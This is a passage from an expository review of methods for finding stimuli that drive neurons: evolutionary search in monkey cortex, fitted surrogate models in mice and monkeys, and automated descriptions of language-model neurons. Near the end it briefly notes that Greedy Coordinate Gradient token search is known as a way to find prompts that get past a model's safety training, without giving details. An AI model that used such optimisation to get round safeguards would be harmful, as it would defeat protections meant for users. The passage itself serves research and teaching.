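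Both searches used CMA-ES, with a smaller step size for BigGAN. As in their comparison of search algorithms, the experimenters mixed images from the two searches in the same recording. They ran 170 paired sessions in two monkeys and kept 154, excluding those that were unstable or shorter than 15 generations. A search counted as successful if the firing rate in two consecutive generations was significantly higher than in the first two. All the IT sites were in posterior IT.

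| Area | Successful with DeePSim | Successful with BigGAN | Stronger images at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | DeePSim |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 | DeePSim |
| Posterior IT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 | No clear difference |

BigGAN's first images evoked stronger responses than DeePSim's in all three areas, including V1. In V1, however, the BigGAN searches failed to improve on these images, probably because BigGAN can't easily produce the isolated patterns that V1 cells prefer. An experimenter who had used only BigGAN might have concluded that V1 cells can't guide a search.

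In posterior IT, when both searches succeeded, the final images reached 82.1% of the site's highest average response with DeePSim and 82.0% with BigGAN. The BigGAN searches made most of their gains in about 18 generations, compared with 22 for DeePSim.

DeePSim's and BigGAN's images had equal scores, but the timing of the responses differed. IT sites responded more strongly to DeePSim's images between 50 and 90 milliseconds after an image appeared, and more strongly to BigGAN's from 110 milliseconds onwards. The search couldn't use this difference because its score was a single average over the whole response.

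### Different pictures with a feature in common

The pictures from the two searches at a site usually looked quite different overall. At one IT site, the DeePSim search ended with a brown curved surface and the BigGAN search with a bird-like creature on grass, and the two pictures evoked similar firing rates. The curve of the bird's neck resembled the edge of the brown surface. The site might have responded to that curve in both pictures, or to two unrelated features.

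Wang and Ponce tested this with AlexNet, which they used only to describe small parts of an image. One of its layers divides each picture into a 13 × 13 grid and gives a list of features for every square. For each search, they mapped how well a weighted sum of each square's features could predict the site's responses to all the images. They then averaged the weights over the most predictive region into a single list, which describes what the site responded to there.

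If a site responds to the same local feature in both kinds of image, the lists from its two searches should be similar. The median correlation was 0.13 for 84 pairs of searches at the same site and 0.004 for searches at different sites. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but 0.13 is a weak correlation, and some pairs had negative correlations. A second comparison used another network to measure how similar the strongest images were. The similarity was 0.414 for pairs from the same site and 0.397 for mismatched pairs, a small difference compared with the spread of about 0.08 within each group.

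Wang and Ponce conclude that shared local features explain the results better than responses to unrelated things. This holds on average, but the differences are small, so there could be many exceptions. At a site that mixes signals from several cells, one cell could respond to DeePSim's picture and its neighbour to BigGAN's. Repeating the test on well-isolated single cells would help settle this.

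### Checking the comparison with gradients

Nobody can check whether gradient ascent would have favoured the same generator in living neurons. Wang and Ponce searched with and without gradients in artificial networks, and DeePSim outperformed BigGAN both ways in every layer they tested, even the final one, whose units represent object categories.

Searching without gradients gave the same answer to this question as searching with them. This agreement makes it less likely that the pattern in the monkeys is a side effect of gradient-free search, although living cells respond less consistently than artificial units.

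DeePSim's lead disappeared in monkey posterior IT but persisted in every layer of the adversarially trained ResNet-50, although it was smaller in the last layers than in earlier ones. An experimenter who had relied on the networks alone would have wrongly expected DeePSim to win in posterior IT too.

### What can go wrong

A generator limits which images a search can find, and it can also add faults to them. DeePSim sometimes adds a patch with a characteristic shape to the right of the image's centre. Ponce and colleagues recognised the patch as a fault of the generator because it also appeared in searches on artificial units. Some faults will be harder to spot. Using two generators helps, but DeePSim and BigGAN differ in their design, their training and the features they use, so the 2026 results don't show which of these differences affects the neurons' responses.

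Some searches fail. In posterior IT, the searches with both generators succeeded in 52 of the 106 sessions, and neither did in 26. If the two outcomes were independent, we would expect about 41 and 15. Something about the site or the day therefore affected both searches, and Wang and Ponce suggest the site's responsiveness or the signal quality. A failed search is thus weak evidence about what a neuron prefers. The earlier studies had higher success rates in IT, with Rose and colleagues reporting 71% in one monkey and 83% in the other, but they used different criteria.

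Recorded signals can also change or disappear. Rose and colleagues found single cells that an electrode picked up for only a few days. In one of the 2019 experiments, a change in the signal from a single cell made the first 15 generations unusable. Even when an electrode still works, experimenters can't be sure that it is recording the same cells. In the 2026 study, 51 of the 87 electrode locations in the two main monkeys were used in only one session. These limits make it hard to measure everything of interest in one neuron, or to test a conclusion on the same neuron later.

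A successful search may also have found only one of several images that make a cell fire strongly. Repeated searches at the same site gave images that shared some features and differed in others. Ponce and colleagues don't claim to have found the best image for any cell, and they doubt that every cell has a single best one. For example, a cell that responds to the same shape in several places would respond equally well to many images.

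### From a peak to a tuning curve

As with units in image networks, even the image that most excites a neuron would show only the top of its response range. A tuning curve describes more, because it shows how the response changes as an image changes step by step.

Wang and Ponce measured such curves after BigGAN searches in four monkeys. They changed the final image's code along 10 to 20 perpendicular directions, choosing the steps so that the images changed by similar amounts in every direction. Each direction had nine images, and the monkey saw each image five to seven times. For 20 directions, that makes 900 to 1,260 presentations, about as many as in a short search.

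If the search has reached a peak, moving away from it in either direction should lower the response, giving a bell-shaped curve. If the search has stopped on a slope, the response should rise in one direction and fall in the other, giving a ramp. Where the search had raised the firing rate strongly, 52% of the curves with a clear effect were bells and 12% were ramps. Where it had done poorly, 25% were bells and 36% were ramps.

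Other researchers had found ramps in cells that respond to faces and had taken them to be a property of the cells. These results suggest that a ramp can also be one side of a bell whose peak lies beyond the images tested. Experimenters can therefore check a search by looking for ramps around its final image, since many ramps suggest that the search stopped too soon.

Measuring around a peak still leaves out images far from it, and some conclusions depend on which images the experimenter uses. Ponce and colleagues showed two monkeys pictures at different positions, sizes and rotations to see whether the neurons kept the same order of preference. The order changed less for photographs than for evolved images. A cell can therefore seem more or less tolerant of such changes depending on how strongly the test images drive it.

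The first images in a search usually evoke weak responses and the last ones strong responses, so a search with 3,000 evaluations also records thousands of responses in the middle of the neuron's range. These responses provide much of the missing information, which experimenters lose if they keep only the best image. Wang and Ponce used all the images and responses from each search to fit a model of the recording site, then used the model's gradients to produce an image that emphasised the features important in the model.

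These responses fill only some of the gaps. The search showed each image once, so every score is noisy, and successive generations resemble one another. Most of the images also lie close to the search's path, and there may be none near a second peak. The reference images can cover part of the remaining space. Some of the 2019 experiments used 2,550 of them, chosen independently of the search's path.

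## Mouse and monkey visual cortex: gradients taken from a fitted model

An experimenter can fit a surrogate model, also called a digital twin, to neurons' responses and follow its gradients to generate images, instead of searching on the living neurons directly. The experimenter then shows the images to the same neurons. Edgar Walker and colleagues named this full cycle an inception loop in 2019.

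### Two days with a mouse

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, ran an inception loop in four steps:

1. Recording. On the first day, an awake mouse with its head held still sees 5,100 greyscale photographs for half a second each. It sees 5,000 of them once and the other 100 ten times. A microscope records fluorescence from several thousand V1 cells at once. The 6,000 presentations take about an hour and a half.
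2. Fitting. Overnight, the researchers train four networks that differ only in their random starting weights, and average their predictions. All the cells share three convolutional layers, and each cell has its own readout, which combines the shared features at one place in the image. Other parts of the network correct for eye movements, pupil size and running.
3. Synthesis. Starting from noise, a program follows the gradient of one cell's predicted response for 1,000 steps. The result is the cell's most exciting input, or MEI.
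4. Verification. On the second day, the mouse sees the synthetic images while the microscope records from the same cells.

The shared layers contain 157,920 adjustable numbers, far too many to determine from one cell's responses to 5,000 photographs. They can be fitted because thousands of cells contribute data to the same layers.

Ding and colleagues tested the fit on the 100 repeated photographs, which they had left out of training. They measured the correlation between predicted and recorded responses and corrected it for the cells' variability, so that a perfect model would score 1. The median score was 0.71 across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice.

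The network receives each image as 64 × 36 pixels. Even if a cell were noiseless, estimating its gradient at a single image by changing one pixel at a time would take 2,305 presentations, more than a third of the first day's recording. The fitted network gives a gradient for every cell at any image without further recording.

### From one best image to twenty

Walker and colleagues used their 2019 loop to find MEIs for cells in mouse V1. Many of the MEIs had shapes that are common in natural scenes and more complex than Gabor patches, the small, soft-edged patches of stripes that V1 cells are usually thought to prefer. In the same year, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used a network model to synthesise images that drove chosen recording sites in monkey V4 unusually strongly.

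These experiments looked for images that excite a neuron as much as possible. Ding and colleagues also wanted to know how an image can change without weakening the response. For each cell they synthesised 20 "varied exciting inputs", which differ from each other as much as possible but should each evoke at least 85% of the response to the MEI. The program starts from 20 noisy copies of the MEI and uses gradients to minimise

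L = average of max(0.85 − r_i/r_MEI, 0) − λ · (smallest distance between any two images).

Here r_i is the predicted response to image i, and r_MEI is the predicted response to the MEI. The first term is zero once the predicted response to every image reaches 85% of r_MEI. The second term makes the two most similar images less alike, and λ sets the weight given to variety.

The researchers first tried this on simulated cells with known behaviour. A simple cell responds to stripes at one exact position, and its 20 images were nearly identical. A complex cell responds to the same stripes wherever the light and dark bars fall, and its images differed in where the bars fell.

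Some mouse cells resembled one of these types, but in many others, one part of the receptive field needed a fixed pattern while the other part responded to almost any patch cut from a particular texture. Ding and colleagues call this new property bipartite invariance.

The researchers then showed the images to eight mice. Across 500 cells, the varied images evoked on average 75% of the response to the MEI, compared with the 85% that the model predicted. As a control, the researchers altered MEIs in random directions, keeping them closer to the original than any of the varied images were. These controls evoked only 55% of the response to the varied images, and photographs equally close to the MEI evoked 63%. A cell therefore tolerates some changes to its MEI much better than others, and the researchers had used the model's gradients to find changes that it tolerates.

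A second test addressed the bipartite description. Images that combined the fixed pattern with random patches of the texture evoked 86% of the response to the varied images, compared with 31% when the texture filled the whole receptive field. This is stronger evidence for the description than the appearance of the synthetic images, because the description predicted responses to images built from it.

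Ding and colleagues also looked for natural equivalents of the MEI by passing 41 million photograph crops through the model. Only 0.006% reached 85% of the predicted response to the MEI, and only 37% of cells had more than 20 such crops. This search needs no gradients, but it needs the model, because showing that many images to a mouse at the first day's pace would take more than a year.

### Steering several sites at once

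A surrogate can also be useful when the goal involves several neurons. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) made small changes to ordinary photographs to try to raise the firing of chosen sites in monkey IT without affecting the other sites they recorded.

On the first day, a monkey saw 10,000 to 11,000 photographs twice each. Ding and colleagues' network learned its features from the mouse recordings, but Gaziv and colleagues started with a ResNet-50 already adversarially trained to classify photographs. They used the monkey recordings mainly to find the combination of the ResNet's features that best predicted each recording site, usually for about ten sites.

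They measured changes in units of σ, the standard deviation of a site's responses to about 50 photographs. Suppose the experimenter wants to excite only the first of three sites, and an altered photograph changes their responses by 3σ, 0.4σ and −0.3σ. The intended effect is 3σ. The side effect is the root mean square of the other two changes, √((0.4² + 0.3²)/2), or about 0.35σ. The program adjusts the pixels by gradient descent for 5,000 steps, increasing the predicted intended effect and penalising predicted side effects above a chosen limit of 0.1σ to 0.5σ.

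The researchers first considered adding one fixed pattern to every photograph, but according to the model this would have no net effect. A nonlinear network has a different gradient at each image, so they computed a separate alteration for each photograph.

In one experiment, a target site fired at 54 to 294 spikes per second for 50 unaltered photographs. The altered versions raised its average to 514, an increase of 5.4σ. Firing rates at two other targets in the same group of seven sites rose by 3.8σ and 3.5σ. Rates at the other sites typically changed very little.

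Gaziv and colleagues then chose targets that combined several sites. Across four experiments in three monkeys, the intended effect averaged 2.7σ. It was 2.6 times as large as the side effects for single photographs. The ratio rose to 4.9 when they averaged the changes over all the photographs, because the side effects differ between photographs and partly cancel.

The average of 2.7σ probably overstates what is possible for an arbitrary target, because in three of the four experiments, eight of the ten targets were those the model had predicted would be easiest. The alterations looked nearly invisible to the researchers, who did not measure whether the monkeys could see them.

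This experiment would be impractical as a direct search. Ten targets and 50 photographs make 500 searches, or 2.5 million steps in all. Even if a single presentation could replace each gradient step, showing all the images at five per second would take almost six days without a break.

### Where the model's gradient differs from the cell's

In both studies, the synthetic images had weaker effects in the animals than in the models. Gaziv and colleagues' model generally predicted which targets would be easier to reach, but it overestimated the size and precision of the effects.

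A model can predict responses to photographs almost perfectly and still have the wrong gradient. Suppose a cell's response is f = x1 and the fitted model is g = x1 + x2. In the photographs, x1 and x2 vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The correlation between the model's predictions and the cell's responses is 0.995, but the model's gradient is (1, 1), 45 degrees from the cell's true gradient of (1, 0). Moving the image a distance of 1 along the model's gradient raises the prediction by 1.41 and the cell's response by 0.71.

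The photographs contain little information about x2 because it hardly varies in them, but gradient ascent can still change x2 as much as x1. If a linear cell has weights w and the fitted model has weights w + e, where the error e is at right angles to w, gradient ascent on the model raises the cell's response by only |w|²/(|w|² + |e|²) of the predicted amount. In the example, w and e have the same length, so the fraction is one half.

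Gaziv and colleagues suggest three reasons for their model's overestimates. Each monkey's visual system may have features that no shared network captures, the ResNet-50 may be a poor model of the visual system in general, or the recordings may not have been enough to link the model's features accurately to the recorded sites.

To test the last possibility, they replaced the monkey with units sampled from the ResNet-50 itself. This guaranteed that the underlying network was correct, so only the links had to be fitted. They fitted these with all the data ImageNet provides, over a million images, but the ratio of intended effects to side effects was still five times lower than predicted. Collecting more recordings may therefore not be enough to make a surrogate's gradients reliable.

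Both studies included precautions to limit such errors. Ding and colleagues blurred the gradient at every step, which discourages fine speckle, and averaged four networks so that any one network's errors would matter less. Gaziv and colleagues used an adversarially trained network, whose gradients are less likely to produce patterns that affect only the network. These precautions resemble the constraints on gradient ascent in image classifiers.

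A more direct check is to measure the cell's own gradient and compare it with the model's, as Goldin and colleagues did in the retina. The two cortical studies instead judged the gradients by how well the resulting images worked. That test shows whether a gradient is useful, but not which parts of it are wrong.

### Images unlike the training photographs

Synthetic images usually differ from the photographs used to train a surrogate, so its predictions for them are extrapolations. Ding and colleagues reset each image's brightness and contrast after every step to values typical of the training photographs. This prevents the program from making an image more and more intense, but the patterns in the image can still be unusual.

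The second day's recordings showed how well the model extrapolated. For the median cell, the correlation between predicted and recorded responses was 0.74 for MEIs and 0.75 for the varied images. These figures include responses to images made for other cells, so the model could predict weak responses as well as strong ones.

Human brain scans also suggest that a surrogate can learn about things missing from its training images. Khosla and Wehbe (2026), in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, trained networks to predict activity in four regions of the visual cortex, including one that responds strongly to faces. When they removed from the training set all images containing a region's preferred category, the networks still mostly preferred that category. Faces apparently share enough features with other things for the network to learn the preference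 indirectly. But a scan measures the combined activity of many neurons, and a general preference for faces doesn't guarantee an accurate gradient at any particular face.

Some of Ding and colleagues' conclusions rest on predictions that they did not check in an animal. They filled the bird and the background in photographs with different striped patterns, then passed pieces of the images through the model. For 99.1% of the modelled cells, the piece with the strongest predicted response contained a boundary between two patterns. They conclude that mouse V1 cells respond preferentially to object boundaries marked by a change in the fineness of the pattern. They found a similar match with boundaries in unaltered bird photographs, again only in the model. Showing the striped images to mice would test the conclusion directly.

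Results from a fitted model cannot always be verified in the animal. Ding and colleagues also used MICrONS, a dataset that combines recordings from one mouse with a map of the connections between its neurons. Making the map required slicing the brain tissue for electron microscopy, so nobody can show that mouse new images. The mouse had been recorded watching videos, so the researchers used an existing model of its responses to video to predict its responses to photographs, then trained their usual kind of network on those predictions.

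The researchers tested this two-stage method on three other mice. In living cells, its varied images evoked 80% of the response to the MEI, close to the predicted 85%. The results for individual cells were less consistent. When they calculated how varied each cell's 20 images were, once with the two-stage model and once with a model fitted directly to photographs, the correlation between the two sets of values was only 0.46.

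In MICrONS, this measure of variety rose by an average of 0.16 from a cell to the cells it connected to, and by 0.14 from a cell to nearby cells it did not connect to. Ding and colleagues interpret this as evidence that V1 cells build up their tolerance to change step by step. The difference is small and barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the analysis includes only 19 of the cells that send the connections. Because measurements of single cells are so inconsistent, the result needs to be confirmed in more cells.

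### Which cells a surrogate covers

Researchers usually study only the cells whose responses their fitted model predicts well. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) required a correlation above 0.4 between a cell's predicted responses and its average recorded responses. In monkeys, 438 V1 neurons (84% of those recorded) and 205 V4 neurons (52%) met this threshold.

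For each of these cells, Lad and colleagues ran 1.2 million photographs through the surrogate and selected the 15 with the strongest predicted responses and the 15 with the weakest. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro model described each of these photographs in detail, then summarised what the descriptions had in common. One V4 cell seemed to respond to glossy, eye-like shapes.

To test a summary, an image generator made new pictures from it. A program then shifted, rotated and resized them to increase the predicted response. For 96.1% of the V4 cells, the best picture had a higher predicted response than 95% of natural photographs. When random photographs were adjusted in the same way, this was true for 8.8% of cells. The results for V1 were almost the same.

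Descriptions of what suppresses a cell worked for 97.6% of the V4 cells tested but only 56.6% of those in V1. Lad and colleagues suggest that exact angles and stripe widths may be hard to describe in words, or hard for an image generator to draw accurately.

The high success rates apply only to cells that passed the filter. Of the recorded V4 neurons, 52% passed and 96.1% of those met the test, so the method successfully described what excites about half of all the recorded V4 neurons. A cell may fail the filter because its responses are too variable or because it responds to something that the surrogate's features don't capture. Leaving out cells of the second kind could make V4 look simpler than it is.

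All the tests took place in the surrogate, and the monkeys never saw the generated pictures. Gemini, the image generator and the network underlying the V4 surrogate learned from similar kinds of images, so they may agree for reasons unrelated to the neurons. The comparison with random photographs makes this unlikely to explain the whole result, but Lad and colleagues say testing the pictures in animals is an essential next step.

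The study made little use of the surrogate's gradients. It ranked photographs, generated pictures from text and tried different positions and sizes. The surrogate's main advantage over a living cell was that it could evaluate more images.

### Similar accuracy, different features

Researchers sometimes study the units inside a surrogate for clues about how the brain works, but these units may not resemble anything in the brain, even if the surrogate predicts the recorded cells accurately. Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, trained eight types of network on the same V1 recordings from three freely moving mice. They then froze the networks and measured how much information about simple stimuli they could extract from the internal features.

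Two of the networks predicted neural activity about equally well, with average correlations of 0.527 and 0.533, and contained nearly the same amount of information about contrast. But when Lima and colleagues used the features to identify which of eight angles a striped pattern had, they were right 77.6% of the time with the first network and 61.4% with the second, where guessing would give 12.5%.

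Across the eight types, networks that predicted the cells better generally also contained more information about angle, with a correlation of 0.79. However, deciding which of two equally accurate surrogates has more brain-like features would require other evidence.

The result is weaker evidence about the gradients of a predicted response with respect to the image, which Lima and colleagues did not compare. Two networks that compute the same function have identical gradients with respect to the image, even if their internal units differ. Ding and colleagues found that a surrogate with a different architecture produced similar sets of varied images for the same cells, so the images may depend less on the choice of network than the internal features do. But both surrogates learned from the same recordings, so they could share errors caused by gaps in the data.

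### Fitting a model or searching directly

Xiao and Kreiman compare the choice between a surrogate and a direct search to the choice between two ways of attacking an image classifier whose weights are secret. An attacker can train a substitute to reproduce the classifier's outputs, use the substitute's gradients to alter an image, and test whether the real classifier also misclassifies the altered image. Alternatively, the attacker can submit images to the real classifier and adjust them according to its outputs. The first approach can fail if the alteration works only on the substitute, and the second may need many more queries.

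For a single neuron, a direct search often needs less data. A typical search with a monkey takes at most 3,000 images. Ding and colleagues needed 6,000 presentations to fit a surrogate, and Gaziv and colleagues needed more than 20,000. A surrogate also requires the experimenter to find the same cells again the next day. Researchers using a microscope can recognise the cells by their positions, but an electrode may have moved.

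When there are many neurons, fitting a surrogate takes fewer presentations than searching directly. Ding and colleagues' 6,000 presentations provided data on more than 2,000 cells in each mouse, fewer than three presentations per cell. A separate search with 3,000 images for each of 2,000 cells would take 6 million. The experimenter can also use the same surrogate to answer new questions later, such as which changes to an image leave a cell's response roughly the same, whereas a direct search would have to start again.

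Verification reduces this advantage somewhat because each cell needs its own images. Ding and colleagues synthesised varied images for 10,228 neurons, but their main test in living animals covered only 500 of them, or about 5%. They chose most of the 500 because their images were unusually varied, although a separate test on randomly chosen cells gave similar results.

No published experiment seems to have used both direct search and a fitted model's gradients to find images for the same cells. Wang and Ponce came close when they fitted models to the responses from their direct searches, but they used the models' gradients to show which features mattered, not to find images to compare with those from the search. A fair comparison would give both methods the same number of image presentations, counting those used to fit the model, and then test the best images from each on the same cells in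 a new recording.

### Evolution with a surrogate at hand

Gradients may not be the best way to search a surrogate. In *NEvo*, Tang, Salehi and colleagues (2026) looked for two-second videos that would strongly activate chosen regions of the human visual cortex. They used a genetic algorithm to search a surrogate that predicts brain-scan responses from the features of V-JEPA 2, a network trained on video.

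NEvo evolves the text prompts for an image or video generator. Each prompt is a list of choices from fixed menus for features such as the subject, the lighting and the type of motion. These choices have no gradient because they are discrete, with no intermediate values between options such as "dancing" and "struggling".

In each generation, the program makes a stimulus from each of 20 prompts and scores it with the surrogate. The best 30% of the prompts become parents, and the program swaps parts between them and randomly changes some of the choices. To save computation, it first uses 400 evaluations to find a good still image, then 200 to find the best way to animate it.

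Tang and colleagues chose this method partly because a video has far more pixel values than an image, and adjusting them directly can produce artefacts instead of coherent events. When the search adjusts prompts instead, the generator keeps the videos fairly realistic, and the researchers can see which choices led to a strong predicted response. As in XDream, the generator limits what the search can find, and here the menus limit it further.

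They also tried a gradient-based alternative, BrainDiVE, which uses a surrogate's gradients to guide an image generator. They adapted it to video and tested it on a region that responds to faces and one that responds to motion. Many of its videos contained artefacts, and the responses predicted for them were below the average for natural videos. NEvo did better in every comparison.

This supports the choice of evolution for video, but it covers only one gradient-based method and two regions. A gradient method designed for video might do better. NEvo's lead over random search was moderate, about half a standard deviation, so some of its success probably comes from well-chosen menus and a good generator. Tang and colleagues used the same surrogate to guide the searches and score the results, and they have not yet shown the videos to people in a scanner.

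## Language-model neurons: finding the text that activates them

Anyone who runs a language model on their own computer can compute exact gradients for its neurons, yet most published descriptions of these neurons don't use them. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The difficulty, as with NEvo's menus, is that there are no intermediate values between one token and another.

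In a model such as GPT-2, "neuron" usually means a unit in one of the feed-forward layers, which process each token's position separately. The neuron has one activation per token, which depends only on that token and the text before it.

### Why a small step lands on no token

The model first converts each token into a fixed list of numbers, its embedding. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers and that of the current token, "cat", is (1, 0). If the neuron's gradient with respect to these numbers is (1, 2), a gradient step of size 0.1 changes the embedding to (1.1, 0.2). No token has that embedding, and the nearest one is probably still "cat".

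Taking many steps before rounding to the nearest token doesn't solve the problem, because rounding can undo the gain. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) cites a 2018 experiment on Google's language model BERT as an example. Trying every passage is impossible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁵⁶ passages of 12 tokens.

### Describing a neuron from its strongest passages

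The simplest way around both problems is to search text that people have already written. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, did this at OpenAI for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, describe the procedure:

1. Collect. A program runs tens of thousands of text excerpts through GPT-2, records the neuron's activation at each token, and keeps the excerpts with the highest activations.
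2. Explain. GPT-4 receives some of these excerpts with their activations and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Simulate. GPT-4 then receives only the description and some test excerpts, and predicts the activation at each token.
4. Score. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

Suppose a neuron's activations on the five words of "the cat ate fresh fish" are 0, 8, 0, 0 and 2. From the description "animals", the simulator might predict 0, 10, 0, 0 and 10, which has a correlation of 0.79 with the actual activations. From "cats", it might predict 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0, which has a correlation of 0.97. The procedure requires activations but no gradients.

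OpenAI's summary of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that the vast majority of neurons scored poorly, though more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8. GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than people did. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so no short description fits them. Bills and colleagues therefore also looked for weighted combinations of neurons that were easier to describe. In layer 10, these combinations had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for single neurons. The researchers found them by following the gradient of the score with respect to the combination's weights. Computing that gradient requires only recorded activations, not backpropagation through GPT-2.

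### Cheaper and better descriptions

The scores from 2023 are now mainly of historical interest. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, described all 458,752 feed-forward neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for about $21,000, or 4.6 cents each. For each neuron, they had a fine-tuned model write 25 descriptions of its positive activations and 25 of its negative ones, and kept the best-scoring description of each kind.

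Generating several descriptions matters because their quality varies widely. For one neuron in the last layer, the five candidates included "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which scored 0.01, and a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", which scored 0.86.

On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55. The expert was one of the researchers and could revise each description after seeing its score. However, the simulator that produced the scores had been trained on automatic descriptions, which may have favoured them. With a simulator without that training, the automatic descriptions still scored higher on average, 0.38 to 0.34. The expert took 3.6 minutes per neuron. At that rate, describing every neuron in the model would take about 27,500 hours.

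Many researchers now describe the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few elements, called features or latents, from a large dictionary. Features tend to respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons do. The same four steps work for features, because the autoencoder computes their activations from the model's recorded activations. EleutherAI estimates that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost between $1,300 and $8,500, depending on the model that writes the descriptions. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000.

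Some of the savings come from simpler tests. According to a survey by Feldhus and Kopf, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) replaced the token-by-token predictions with yes-or-no judgements. Newer methods also change the form of the description. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several language-model agents, one of which splits the description into independent conditions, any of which might activate the neuron. This suits polysemantic neurons better than a single phrase does.

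### Patterns that change with the dataset

A pattern in a neuron's top passages may come from the dataset rather than the neuron. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found an example in neuron 221 of BERT's last layer. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that activated it most were about the meaning of a song. In Wikipedia, the top sentences began with a date and described an event, and in novels they described characters taking things out of briefcases and pockets. A researcher who had used only one of these collections would have seen a clear pattern and described the neuron wrongly.

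Two annotators, who didn't know how each set of ten sentences had been chosen, both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of randomly drawn sets. But each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Random combinations of neurons produced patterns just as often (82%), so finding a pattern doesn't show that a neuron has a special role. In image classifiers, by contrast, Bau and colleagues found that single units matched concepts better than random combinations did.

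Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute most of the illusion to BERT giving similar sentences similar activations. The ten sentences that activate a neuron most are therefore often close together in activation space and on the same topic. The four datasets occupy different regions of that space, so the topic changes with the dataset. Some of the patterns may also have been imaginary, since annotators differed widely in how often they found one.

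Some neurons did track the same words in all four datasets. The researchers divided the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Such a trend appeared for 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs in any single dataset. It appeared in all four for 1.9%, a small share but far more than chance would produce.

These "neurons" are entries in the list of 768 numbers that BERT's last layer produces for a whole sentence, not feed-forward units that respond to each token. An informal look at two earlier layers suggested the same problem. It is less clear how often this problem affects neurons in newer models, but it could affect any description based on one collection of text. In 2026, for example, one Llama feature's page on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing neurons and features, gave an unscored description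 by GPT-4o-mini and took its examples from 24,576 passages in a single collection.

### Testing a description on other text

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets. Researchers can also take test passages from the whole range of a neuron's activations, for example the same number from each tenth of the range. Choi and colleagues tested each description on the 20 passages that activated the neuron most and five random ones, which gives little evidence about moderate activations. They noticed that some of the model behaviours they wanted to understand depended on moderately active neurons.

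Writing new passages tests a description more directly, because the researcher can include cases that are rare in the original text. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) used this approach to check 300 of the descriptions by Bills and colleagues that had scored at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 listed words or phrases that fitted each description and put them into sentences. The neurons responded to only 64% of these phrases. The descriptions also covered only half of the phrases that activated the neurons in a large collection of text. One neuron was described as responding to days of the week, but it did not respond to "Thursday" in one sentence and did respond to part of a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

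Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as a response, so a weak response to an unrelated word was as serious an error as a strong one. A higher threshold might have improved the results for some neurons, but these descriptions were among the highest-scoring 0.6% of all the descriptions.

A wrong description can get a high score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The description is scored on ten excerpts, five with top activations and five random. The top excerpts all contain "2000". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random ones does is about 0.5%, so the error would almost always go unnoticed. A test that deliberately includes "2001" would reveal the error.

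SASC, a method by Chandan Singh, Aliyah Hsu and colleagues, describes a neuron by summarising the short phrases that evoke its strongest responses. A language model then writes new text that fits the summary, and SASC measures how much more strongly the neuron responds to this text than to unrelated text. Atkinson and Feucht note that the method also works on brain scans of people listening to or reading language, since it needs only a number for each piece of text. In a test on artificial modules with known preferences, SASC identified 88% of them correctly, though the phrases came from the same dataset as the preferences, which probably made the task easier.

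A test on new text can still be poor, because its quality also depends on how the score is calculated. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If the evaluator looks only at the pictures that activate the neuron, the description "animal" gets a perfect score, because they all show animals. If the evaluator checks only whether pictures that fit the description activate the neuron, "dog" gets a perfect score. The overlap measure that Bau and colleagues used for image units avoids both errors, giving 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

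Oikarinen and colleagues then tested 18 scoring methods by removing half of the correct labels for a concept or adding extra ones. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Only five methods passed, including the overlap measure and ordinary correlation. Correlation failed when calculated on a mixture of top and random examples, the method that gave Bills and colleagues and Choi and colleagues their highest scores. The difference in average response, the kind of score SASC uses, also failed. With that score, "dogs" would rate almost as high as "pets" as a description of the pet neuron, because text about dogs activates the neuron as much as text about pets in general does.

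### Letting the gradient choose which tokens to try

With text, a program can still use the gradient as a guide to which tokens to try. In the example with "cat" at (1, 0) and a gradient of (1, 2), suppose another token is at (0, 2). Swapping it in would change the embedding by (−1, 2), so the gradient predicts a rise of −1 + 4 = 3 in the neuron's activation. For a token at (−1, 0.5), it predicts a fall of 1. One backward pass gives this prediction for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the passage.

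The predictions are rough because the gradient describes only small changes, and a swap is a large one. The program therefore runs the most promising swaps through the model and keeps the one that does best. This method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, became known as a way to find prompts that get past a model's safety training.

On its own, it produces gibberish. Thompson and colleagues' version, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), also rewards fluency by maximising

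f(t) − λ · (average surprise per token of t).

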